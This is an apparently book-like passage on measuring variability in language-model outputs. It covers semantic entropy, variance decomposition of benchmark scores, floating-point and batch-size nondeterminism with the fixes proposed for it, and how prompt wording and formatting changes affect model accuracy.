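Every measure so far assumes that a computer can tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for "A" and "B" but harder when one answer can be phrased in several ways. Suppose ten runs give the time of a meeting as "two o'clock" four times, "14:00" three times, "2 pm" twice and "three o'clock" once. Treating each phrasing as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning splits them nine to one and reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits, because most of the apparent variation was in the phrasing.

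*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, the usual way of doing the second count. The researcher samples several answers, groups those that mean the same and calculates the entropy of the groups. A smaller language model does the grouping by testing for entailment. It puts two answers together only if each follows from the other in the context of the question. When checked against 300 answers that people had labelled, this test was right 92.7 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 per cent on another.

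The two-way test is strict. "Queens, New York" implies "New York City", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two birthplaces that Thinking Machines got for Richard Feynman would count as different answers. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives a similar example, in which two correct descriptions of mammals fail the test because only one adds "like humans and dogs". A newer variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), replaces the entailment test with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and groups answers by the distances between them. This avoids an all-or-nothing test but requires choosing how close answers must be to count as the same.

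The original method weights each group by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Where a company hides those probabilities, a researcher has to count answers instead, and the small-sample problem returns. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy calculated from the usual ten answers was too low on average, because some of the meanings a model could produce had not yet appeared. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and the paper adapts one of their classic estimates. If ten answers form groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, then two of the ten have a meaning seen only once. The classic estimate is then that the sample covers about 80 per cent of the possible meanings, which suggests five meanings in all instead of the four observed. The adapted version brought the ten-answer entropy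 closer to a hundred-answer benchmark in all twenty combinations of five small open models and four sets of questions.

Scaling semantic entropy can make the scores misleading. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* divides it by the logarithm of the number of runs, so that scores fall between 0 and 1 and are comparable for different numbers of runs. This makes sense if every run could produce a new meaning, but it does not work for a question with three possible answers. A 7/2/1 split over ten runs scores 0.35 and a 67/24/9 split over a hundred runs scores 0.18, although the two distributions are nearly the same. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of possible answers instead gives 0.73 and 0.75.

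For questions with short, fixed answers, the grouping step may be unnecessary. Arana and colleagues report that plain entropy predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy. This result was almost inevitable, however, because their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match after standardizing their format. They acknowledge that the two measures are functionally equivalent on such tasks.

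These scores may not match what a reader would call consistent. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared them with human ratings. The study used 50 questions about short stories and 50 prompts that real users had typed into chatbots, and collected ten responses to each from one of three small open models. Then 2,976 participants rated how similar pairs of responses were in meaning on a six-point scale, with at least five ratings per pair. A response's human consistency score was its average similarity to the other nine.

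The best existing automated score, which compares responses by their embeddings, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order.) Semantic entropy did worse. The automated comparisons matched people's ratings better on the story questions than on the real prompts. For the Llama model's responses, the correlation for pairs fell from 0.91 to 0.70.

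A correlation of 0.80 is good enough to separate prompts with stable answers from those with unstable ones, but too weak to support fine distinctions. Part of the gap from a perfect correlation may come from the human raters, who agreed with one another only moderately. Semantic entropy was also at a disadvantage because it treats two answers as either the same or different, while the participants could choose from six grades. Researchers comparing models with people can avoid much of this difficulty by asking questions with fixed options.

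### Splitting the variance

A measure for one question cannot show why scores differ across a whole study. For that, researchers split the variance. Let $Y_{ivr}$ be the score on question $i$ with wording $v$ on run $r$. Then

$$Y_{ivr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + (\alpha\phi)_{iv} + \rho_{ivr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how far question $i$ lies above or below it, and $\phi_v$ is the effect that wording $v$ has on every question. The interaction term $(\alpha\phi)_{iv}$ is the extra effect of wording $v$ on question $i$, and $\rho_{ivr}$ is whatever changes from run to run. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, and each of these variances is called a *variance component*.

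The interaction is easy to overlook. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly at these rates:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Question 2 | 30% | 50% |

The wording shifts each question by 20 points, but the shifts cancel out in the average, which is 60 per cent for both wordings. $\phi_v$ is therefore zero and does not reflect these shifts.

To separate the interaction between question and wording from variation between runs, a study must run the same question in the same wording at least twice. Many studies of prompts run each prompt only once. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) criticise this practice in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, because any difference between two prompts could then be due to variation between runs.

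The same equation works for people if occasions replace runs and terms are added for the person. Repeated runs of one prompt provide no data for those added terms.

### Total evaluation error

The fullest version for language models comes from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing calls the framework total evaluation error, after the survey researchers' idea of total survey error, and builds it on generalizability theory, which psychologists developed to find out how much a test score depends on the rater, the item and the day. The equation extends the one above to the temperature $h$ and the model $m$, each with its own interactions:

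$$Y_{ivhmr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \phi_v + (\alpha\phi)_{iv} + \tau_h + (\phi\tau)_{vh} + (\alpha\tau)_{ih} + \lambda_m + (\phi\lambda)_{vm} + (\alpha\lambda)_{im} + \epsilon_{ivhm} + \rho_{ivhmr}.$$

A score is the overall average, plus separate effects of the item, the prompt wording, the temperature and the model, plus five interactions between pairs of these, plus a remainder for the exact combination, plus run-to-run noise. The analysis treats items and wordings as random samples from all those a researcher might have used, and temperatures and models as fixed, because researchers usually choose those on purpose.

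Messing's first data set came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that tests whether models respond acceptably to hazardous requests. Other language models, called judges, grade the responses. Messing took 36 of the benchmark's prompts and the responses of four models from late 2025, which left 141 items after three refusals were excluded. Three judges graded the items repeatedly, under several wordings of the grading instructions.

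| Source | Share of the variance of the average safety score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% |
| Run-to-run noise | under 0.5% |

Prompt wording by itself contributed almost nothing to the variation, while the interaction between wording and judge contributed 12.4 per cent. A rewording that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient has little effect on the panel's average, but it considerably changes the results for anyone who relies on a single judge.

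The second data set was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects and is scored with an answer key instead of judges. Messing used 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. The questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance of the average score, and the prompt terms together for 2.7 per cent. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across the four wordings.

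That 2.7 per cent depends on which prompts are counted. Messing excluded a fifth wording because its answer format differed from the others. It left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If those replies had been counted as wrong, the prompt terms' share would have been 70 per cent. The exclusion fits the definition of brittleness, since a prompt that omits the answer format is a less complete request. But a definition that can move the result from 3 to 70 per cent deserves as much scrutiny as the statistics. The definition also helps explain how Brittlebench, another 2026 project, could attribute nearly half of the variance in performance to changes that preserve meaning.

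All of these are shares of the variance of an *average*, and they can look nothing like the shares for single answers. In a simplified design with one model and one temperature, $N$ items, $V$ wordings and $R$ runs of each combination, the squared standard error of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NVR}.$$

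Each component of the variance shrinks only when the researcher samples more of its source. With hypothetical variances of 0.20 for items, 0.01 for prompts, 0.02 for the interaction and 0.02 for runs, the prompt is the smallest source of variance in a single answer, at 4 per cent of the total. Averaging over 100 items with one wording reduces the item variance to 0.002 and the interaction and run variances to 0.0002 each. The prompt variance stays at 0.01, which is now 81 per cent of the total.

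| Design | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 wording, 1 run | 100 | 0.111 |
| 100 items, 1 wording, 10 runs | 1,000 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 items, 1 wording, 1 run | 1,000 | 0.101 |
| 100 items, 5 wordings, 1 run | 500 | 0.064 |

Repeating the same wording ten times leaves the standard error at about 0.11, while using five different wordings once each cuts it to 0.064 with half as many calls. With only one wording, even ten times as many questions would help little, because they would all share that wording's quirks.

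A researcher who used one wording and calculated the standard error from the spread of scores across items, as is usual, would miss the prompt term completely. In this example, the calculation would give 0.049 with 100 items and 0.015 with 1,000, when the true figures are 0.111 and 0.101, so it understates the error by a larger factor as items are added. Messing demonstrated the same effect with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. Three judge models scored each match under five wordings, and the target value was the average over all fifteen combinations. Confidence intervals based on one judge and one wording should have contained that value 95 per cent of the time, but at 2,000 matches they did so only 78 per cent of the time. Errors of this kind can be large enough to reverse a study's conclusion.

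Prompts have far more influence in the example than they had in the MMLU data, where the best use of a budget was to add questions first and wordings only after the questions ran out. In the safety data, using three wordings and three judges without any repeats cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with using one of each. The full design of five wordings, three judges and eight runs cut it by only another 5 per cent, at more than ten times the cost. In both datasets, repeating the same prompt was the least useful way to make the average more precise, but it is the only way to learn the shape of an answer distribution.

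The framework measures reliability, so it cannot show whether the judges are right. It also has no separate term for the reasoning that many models write before they answer, so variation from that reasoning ends up in the remainder $\epsilon$.

### Why studies disagree about the share of the run

Published figures for run-to-run variation range from about 1 per cent of the total variation to about a third. The higher figures come from Haase and colleagues, who asked 12 models for alternative uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts, ran each prompt 100 times on each model at the provider's default settings, and had software score the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5.

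| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Run | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Five of the ten prompts gave substantially different instructions, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, so the 36.4 per cent for prompts does not measure brittleness. Four others made only minor changes to the basic prompt, including synonyms and spelling errors, and scored about the same as it did for originality. The lower run share for originality may be partly due to averaging. Each response contained about 48 ideas on average, and its originality score was the mean of their scores, which would smooth out much of the random variation.

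*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models and, separately, ten reasoning strategies on the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. Both comparisons used six tasks, ranging from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets, with 30 runs planned for each combination. Repeat effects explained 0.6 per cent of the variance in the comparison of models and 1.2 per cent in the comparison of strategies. Repeat effects, the task, the system, the question and the number of tokens used together left 26.7 per cent of the variance unexplained in the first comparison and 24.8 per cent in the second.

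Much of the disagreement with the creative study probably comes from how each defines a run effect. In *ReasonBENCH*, a repeat effect is a shift in the average of a whole run. If a rerun turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the average doesn't change, so the repeat effect is zero even though ten answers changed. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, independently on every run. The run-to-run variance is 0.25 for a single question and 0.0025 for the average, a hundred times smaller. Changes to individual answers therefore appear to be counted in the unexplained quarter of the variation. Adding that quarter to the repeat effects gives 26 to 27 per cent, well within the creative study's range.

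Each source's share of the variance also depends on the questions. Haase and colleagues used a single task, so their total contains no variance between questions. *ReasonBENCH* mixes easy questions with very hard ones, which increases the total and reduces every other source's share. In the design example, run noise accounts for 8 per cent of the variance of a single answer. If all the questions were equally difficult, there would be no item variance, and the same run noise would account for 40 per cent. Shares from different studies can be compared only if the studies vary the same things.

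One run is not enough to compare two systems, even when the repeat share is only 1 per cent. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in only 77 per cent of head-to-head runs. To look for the source of the spread, Potatmitis and colleagues ran three strategies on three of the tasks at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. In the combinations that varied at all, the scores were about as spread out at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases they were more spread out at zero. Sampling noise therefore cannot be the whole explanation. They leave other possible causes, including the way servers batch requests and the randomness built into the strategies, to future work.

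## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

In *ReasonBENCH*, the scores of some reasoning strategies varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, although greedy decoding involves no random draw. Experiments that send the same prompt many times at temperature zero isolate one possible cause, numerical nondeterminism, and several also test ways to remove it.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

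A small example shows how rounding makes the order of additions matter. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 twice and ends at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Thinking Machines gives a starker example from ordinary computer arithmetic:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \quad\text{but}\quad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

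The 0.1 disappears from the first sum because it is too small to change a number with twenty zeros. The company also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true total was zero, but the computer returned 102 different answers.

Most language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. A GPU can let each core add its part to a running total as soon as it finishes, which makes the order depend on which core is quickest. The software that computes a model's next token hardly ever uses this method, although it is a common explanation for why the order changes. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives roughly that explanation, and Thinking Machines quotes the passage to correct it. When the company multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

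The order of addition depends on the size of the batch. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and computes the next token for all of them together. In a large batch, each core can work through one request's sum from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and then adds up the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. Users can't control how many other people are using the service, so the same prompt may go through different arithmetic at noon and at midnight. The number of GPUs that share a model also affects the order, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) explains.

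The resulting differences in token scores are tiny and usually don't change which token scores highest. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, and the two replies diverge.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, observed this by sending 350 requests to the open model Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then under a realistic load. The two replies to a request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. After the first mismatch, most disagreed again almost immediately. (The comparison went position by position, so one extra word would count as lasting disagreement even if the rest of the reply were the same.)

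### Rare flips, many different replies

The thousand replies about Richard Feynman, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions. The most common version appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time. Only eight replies first differed from the rest at his birthplace, so most of the differences arose later. Thinking Machines then replaced the routines that add numbers with ones that keep the same order for every batch size, and all thousand replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, because removing the proposed cause removed all the variation.

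Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, counted how often batching changes a token, ignoring everything after the first change in a reply. Across five open models and three sets of mathematics and programming problems, batching changed between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of tokens. Even at 0.48 per cent, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B on one mathematics set, about 62 per cent of 200-token replies would contain a change if every token carried that risk independently. When the researchers corrected the model only where a change occurred, about once per reply, every complete reply matched the reference.

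### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the equipment, running four open models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They repeated this in three number formats. BF16, a common format for running models, stores 7 binary digits of a number's fractional part, while FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. One of their tests was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

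| Standard deviation of AIME accuracy across 12 configurations, in percentage points | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The abstract's "up to 9% variation in accuracy" refers to the largest standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been wider. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 9.15 points must span at least 17.5 points. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the best configuration solved at least six more problems than the worst. The abstract's difference of 9,000 tokens in response length is also a standard deviation, averaged over the problems.

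AIME is a very small test, though. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although the text of the reply changed between configurations for 99.6 per cent of the problems. Most of those changes either did not affect whether the answer was correct or offset one another. In FP32, the text changed for 5.8 per cent of the problems.

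*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Atil and colleagues that found accuracy differences of up to 15 per cent between runs with identical input at temperature zero. The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, since it documented the problem before Thinking Machines traced it to batch size.

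Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling, at a temperature of 0.7. They averaged the DeepSeek-Qwen model's accuracy on AIME over 16 runs, and the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 runs, it was 0.4 in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. They attribute this spread largely to limited precision, but ordinary sampling noise could account for it. If a typical answer has a variance of 0.1, sampling alone would produce a standard error of 1.4 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64. The main effect of rounding here is probably that the same seed no longer gives the same reply, which prevents exact reproduction but adds little to the uncertainty of an average.

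### Which tokens rounding can change

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined token probabilities instead of generated text. The researchers ran ten exam questions 50 times each alongside other prompts, using four open models and four types of GPU. Rounding changed the raw scores of likely and unlikely tokens by similar amounts, but it noticeably changed only probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

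The softmax function explains this. If rounding changes a token's score by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

A score change of 0.1 moves a probability of 50 per cent by 2.5 points but a probability of 99 per cent by only 0.1 points. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.8 per cent and "have" 43.9 per cent in one configuration. In another, the probabilities were 46.64 per cent for "know" and 46.65 per cent for "have", so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

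The pattern was similar for all the models and GPUs that Fu and colleagues tested, including Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They conclude that some models are less stable than others mainly because their top candidates for the next token more often have nearly equal probabilities, or because they write longer replies. If so, a researcher could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how easily rounding errors would change a model's output.

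Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that token changes were even more concentrated in near-ties in a small Qwen model running in FP16. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 tokens, all among the 4 per cent of cases where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. The smallest disturbance was 8 times larger in BF16 than in FP16, and 8,192 times larger in FP16 than in FP32. These ratios are as expected, because FP16 has 3 more binary digits of precision than BF16, and FP32 has 13 more than FP16.

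In the same study, batching changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of all cases when texts were 256 tokens long, but never when they were 512 tokens long, at any of the three batch sizes tested. A researcher who happened to test only 512-token texts would have missed the problem and concluded that the system was deterministic.

Published results conflict on whether larger batches increase variation. Fu and colleagues found that they do, Yuan and colleagues found that they reduce it, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no effect. The first two results may be compatible because the studies compared different things. Yuan and colleagues' figures show the effect of changing the GPU setup at a given batch size, whereas Fu and colleagues kept the GPU the same and varied the other prompts in the batch.

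### Hidden randomness as a temperature

Messina and Scotta propose expressing all this hidden randomness as a single number, the *background temperature*. If a system set to temperature zero varies as much as a perfectly repeatable system would at temperature 0.05, its background temperature is 0.05. Let $I$ stand for the conditions on the server, such as its load and hardware, and let $T_n(I)$ be the equivalent temperature under those conditions. The background temperature is the average over conditions:

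$$T_{\mathrm{bg}} = \mathbb{E}_I[T_n(I)].$$

To estimate it for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, they asked the model 200 questions 100 times each at temperature zero and cut off the answers at 32 tokens. For each question they recorded the share of answers identical to the most common one. They then put the same questions to a small open model, used as a reference, at a range of known temperatures and looked for the temperature that gave the most similar shares. One reference model gave 0.05 and another gave 0.10, for an average of 0.075. Using only 30 questions, they estimated 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all four.

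The analogy with temperature has some merit, because a very low temperature also affects mostly near-ties. At 0.05, a token that scores 0.1 below the top token has a 12 per cent chance of being drawn, while one that scores 0.5 below has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. But the results from the two reference models differed by a factor of two, and a 32-token limit hides later differences. The Feynman replies were identical for 102 tokens, so that prompt would have appeared perfectly stable under this method.

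Repeated runs at temperature zero aren't independent draws. Requests that go through the same arithmetic get the same reply, so a server with little traffic could return the same reply all night and a different one the next morning. A background temperature therefore describes a service at the time of measurement, and it could change even if the model doesn't.

### Remedies and their costs

Thinking Machines' remedy is to make kernels, the routines that carry out operations on a GPU, *batch-invariant*, so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. In its test on an 8-billion-parameter model, a thousand short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the deterministic version, which fell to 42 after some optimisation. The serving program SGLang has adopted the kernels, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL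 Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent. Another serving program, vLLM, also offers the feature, though its *Batch Invariance* page still labelled it beta in July 2026.

The slowdown can affect people who didn't ask for deterministic replies. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together on SGLang, which generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required a deterministic reply, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. Batch-invariant kernels also don't guarantee the same result when a model runs on a different number of GPUs. That guarantee requires another set of kernels.

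Higher precision makes flips rarer, even though the order of addition can still vary. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 was nearly deterministic, but it needs twice the memory and running time of BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It uses 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, but up to 3.4 per cent of replies still diverged.

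Selective re-checking lets the model run at full speed and corrects it afterwards. LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, re-computes every token in blocks of a fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. The operator can switch this on for individual requests. Chu and colleagues' MarginGate re-checks a token only when the top two scores are close. They compared the extra running time on one GPU with batches of eight:

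| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | 354% | 345% |
| LLM-42, re-checks every token | 65% | 72% |
| MarginGate, re-checks close calls | 29% | 85% |

MarginGate had to re-check 19 per cent of Llama's tokens before every test reply matched. For the DeepSeek reasoning model it had to re-check 50 per cent, which took longer than checking every token. Part of that time was spent restarting the reply after each correction, as the prototype has to do. A more basic limitation is that MarginGate may miss some flips on new problems, because the researchers set each model's threshold to the lowest value that worked on their test problems.

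Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead of the software. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever the model's top two scores, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$, were less than a margin $m$ apart:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)})\bigr).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual training penalty and $\lambda$ is the weight of the new penalty. They set $m$ to twice the size of a near-worst-case disturbance, because rounding can lower the top score and raise the second-highest at the same time.

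They tested this on school mathematics problems with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty reduced flips by 35 per cent, and the share of replies that changed with batch size fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, to 33.1 per cent. The abstract gives the drop in accuracy as 1.3 to 2.9 points, but the lower figure comes from a weaker setting that removed only about 10 per cent of the flips. The training did not shrink the hardware's largest disturbances, and the benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

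Fine-tuning has another drawback for studying a model's uncertainty, which is that the penalty changes the answer distribution. It makes the model favor its preferred token more strongly, whether or not that token is right. Batch-invariant kernels only make the calculation of the distribution repeatable.

### The argument against determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to making deterministic replies the norm. They argue that a language model is a distribution over possible replies, and that reducing it to one reply per prompt hides its uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning and its rare harmful outputs. They compare this with the history of GLUE, a set of language tests with a single overall score. Models matched human scores on it within about two years, but later work found that simple rewordings could still make them fail.

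The first experiment tested 17 models on four GLUE tasks. Each model answered the original questions and several altered versions that kept the same correct answer. In the "deterministic" condition, the model gave one answer using greedy decoding. In the "stochastic" condition, it gave ten answers at temperature 0.7, and the researchers took the majority vote. They measured robustness as accuracy on the altered versions divided by accuracy on the originals. Claude scored 0.85 to 0.91 with voting and 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding, and most other models also scored higher with voting.

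This experiment compares voting with greedy decoding, so it cannot show that batch-invariant kernels do harm. Deterministic arithmetic is compatible with random sampling. LMSYS explains that users can give each request its own seed at temperatures above zero, and SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation confirms that deterministic mode supports non-greedy sampling. A researcher could draw ten answers with ten seeds, take the vote, and later replay all ten on the same hardware and software.

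Majority voting is also a strange way to defend variability, because it discards the minority answers. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer and becomes more repeatable. Its advantage may come from averaging over different lines of reasoning, as in the earlier example where the most likely opening led to "yes" but "no" was the more probable answer overall.

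The point about rare harmful outputs is more convincing. If a harmful reply has a 1 per cent chance, 100 samples will include it at least once about 63 per cent of the time, while a single greedy run will usually miss it. But rounding noise would usually miss it too, because it rarely changes the output unless two tokens are nearly tied. Safety testers therefore need to sample deliberately rather than leave the rounding noise unfixed and rely on it.

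Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They consider deterministic modes indispensable for debugging and some kinds of training, and they want variation to reflect "true model uncertainty rather than uncontrolled numeric noise". Batch-invariant kernels serve that purpose. Their argument is a reason not to judge a model by one greedy reply, but it doesn't justify keeping numerical nondeterminism.

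### Near-ties and human indecision

Numerical nondeterminism comes from server load and rounding, neither of which carries any information about people. It does show where a model is nearly undecided, but the counts from repeated greedy runs would be a misleading measure of its uncertainty, as the Feynman test shows. If the 992 to 8 split reflected the underlying probabilities, the token that began "New York City" would have had less than a hundredth of the probability of the one that began "Queens", and rounding would have been very unlikely to put it ahead. The two probabilities were probably much closer. The split mostly shows how often the server's arithmetic happened to favour each token, and sampling at temperature 1 would probably have divided the replies far more evenly.

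Repeated greedy runs can also make an uncertain model look completely certain. If a model assigns a probability of 70 per cent to one answer and 30 per cent to another, it will usually return the first on every run, because rounding errors are too small to close the gap.

People who are nearly indifferent can also change their answers for trivial reasons, but in Zaller and Feldman's theory those reasons change what people think of about the subject, as when the teacher thought of schools in May and not in June. Rounding can reverse the order of any two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, whatever the subject. These include "know" and "have", where the choice may make no difference to the meaning. To find out where a model is almost evenly split between answers with different meanings, a researcher has to look at the token probabilities or sample deliberately.

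## Experiments that change the prompt but not its meaning

Rounding changes a greedy answer only where two tokens are almost tied. Changing the prompt alters the numbers used to compute every token score, so it can change answers that rounding would never affect. Estimates of the share of variation due to prompt brittleness range from under 3 per cent to about half, depending on which changes researchers make, what they measure and how they decide whether an answer is right.

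### The early gaps

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and separators, and found differences in accuracy of up to 76 percentage points, the largest with Llama 2 13B. The same year, Mizrahi and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions. The rewordings changed the models' ranking as well as their scores, according to Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

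Those models are now obsolete, and a maximum of 76 points is a poor guide to the effect of a typical change. But small changes also had large effects on later models. Many tests put a few worked examples before the question, and the prompt's writer must choose how to separate them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator and changed nothing else. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. By choosing the separator, they could rank any of these models first.

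GPT-4o had an even wider gap, from 78.6 per cent with "@" to 33.0 per cent with "?". Its average over the 30 separators was 69.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The gap between the best and worst options can therefore depend heavily on one bad option.

### What Brittlebench changed

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes on newer models. Its 15 changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes include typing errors, split or merged words, extra spaces and the deletion of common words such as "of". Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Added context means a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. The fourth group is paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote by changing the question's vocabulary, changing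 its syntax or rewording it freely.

A change counted as preserving meaning if the right answer stayed the same and the prompt still contained everything needed to reach it. To check the four riskiest word-level changes, the researchers had GPT-5 review 2,400 altered questions. It flagged only five as having lost crucial information, for example because splitting the phrase "greater than" had obscured a comparison. Three experts labelled a smaller set, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94 per cent of the time. Since GPT-5 flagged so few questions, most of the mismatches were probably cases where an expert thought information had gone missing. The true share of questions that lost crucial information could therefore be several per cent.

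Some of the changes are also obvious. The default setting for typing errors gave each word a 50% chance of containing one, though a patient reader could still answer most of the resulting questions.

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero, and six open models. They used six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC and GPQA, on school and university subjects; TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; and two tests of mathematics and logic. The table shows how far average accuracy fell under the most damaging change in each group, for prompts without worked examples.

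| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
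| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The fall of about 21 per cent reported in the abstract matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt. The model's accuracy, averaged over the six tests, dropped from 43.5 to 21.9 per cent. That is the largest drop in the table, and most of the others are below 10 points. Paraphrases had little effect on any model except GPT-5, and they made both Llama 3.1 models more accurate. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language when paraphrasing them.

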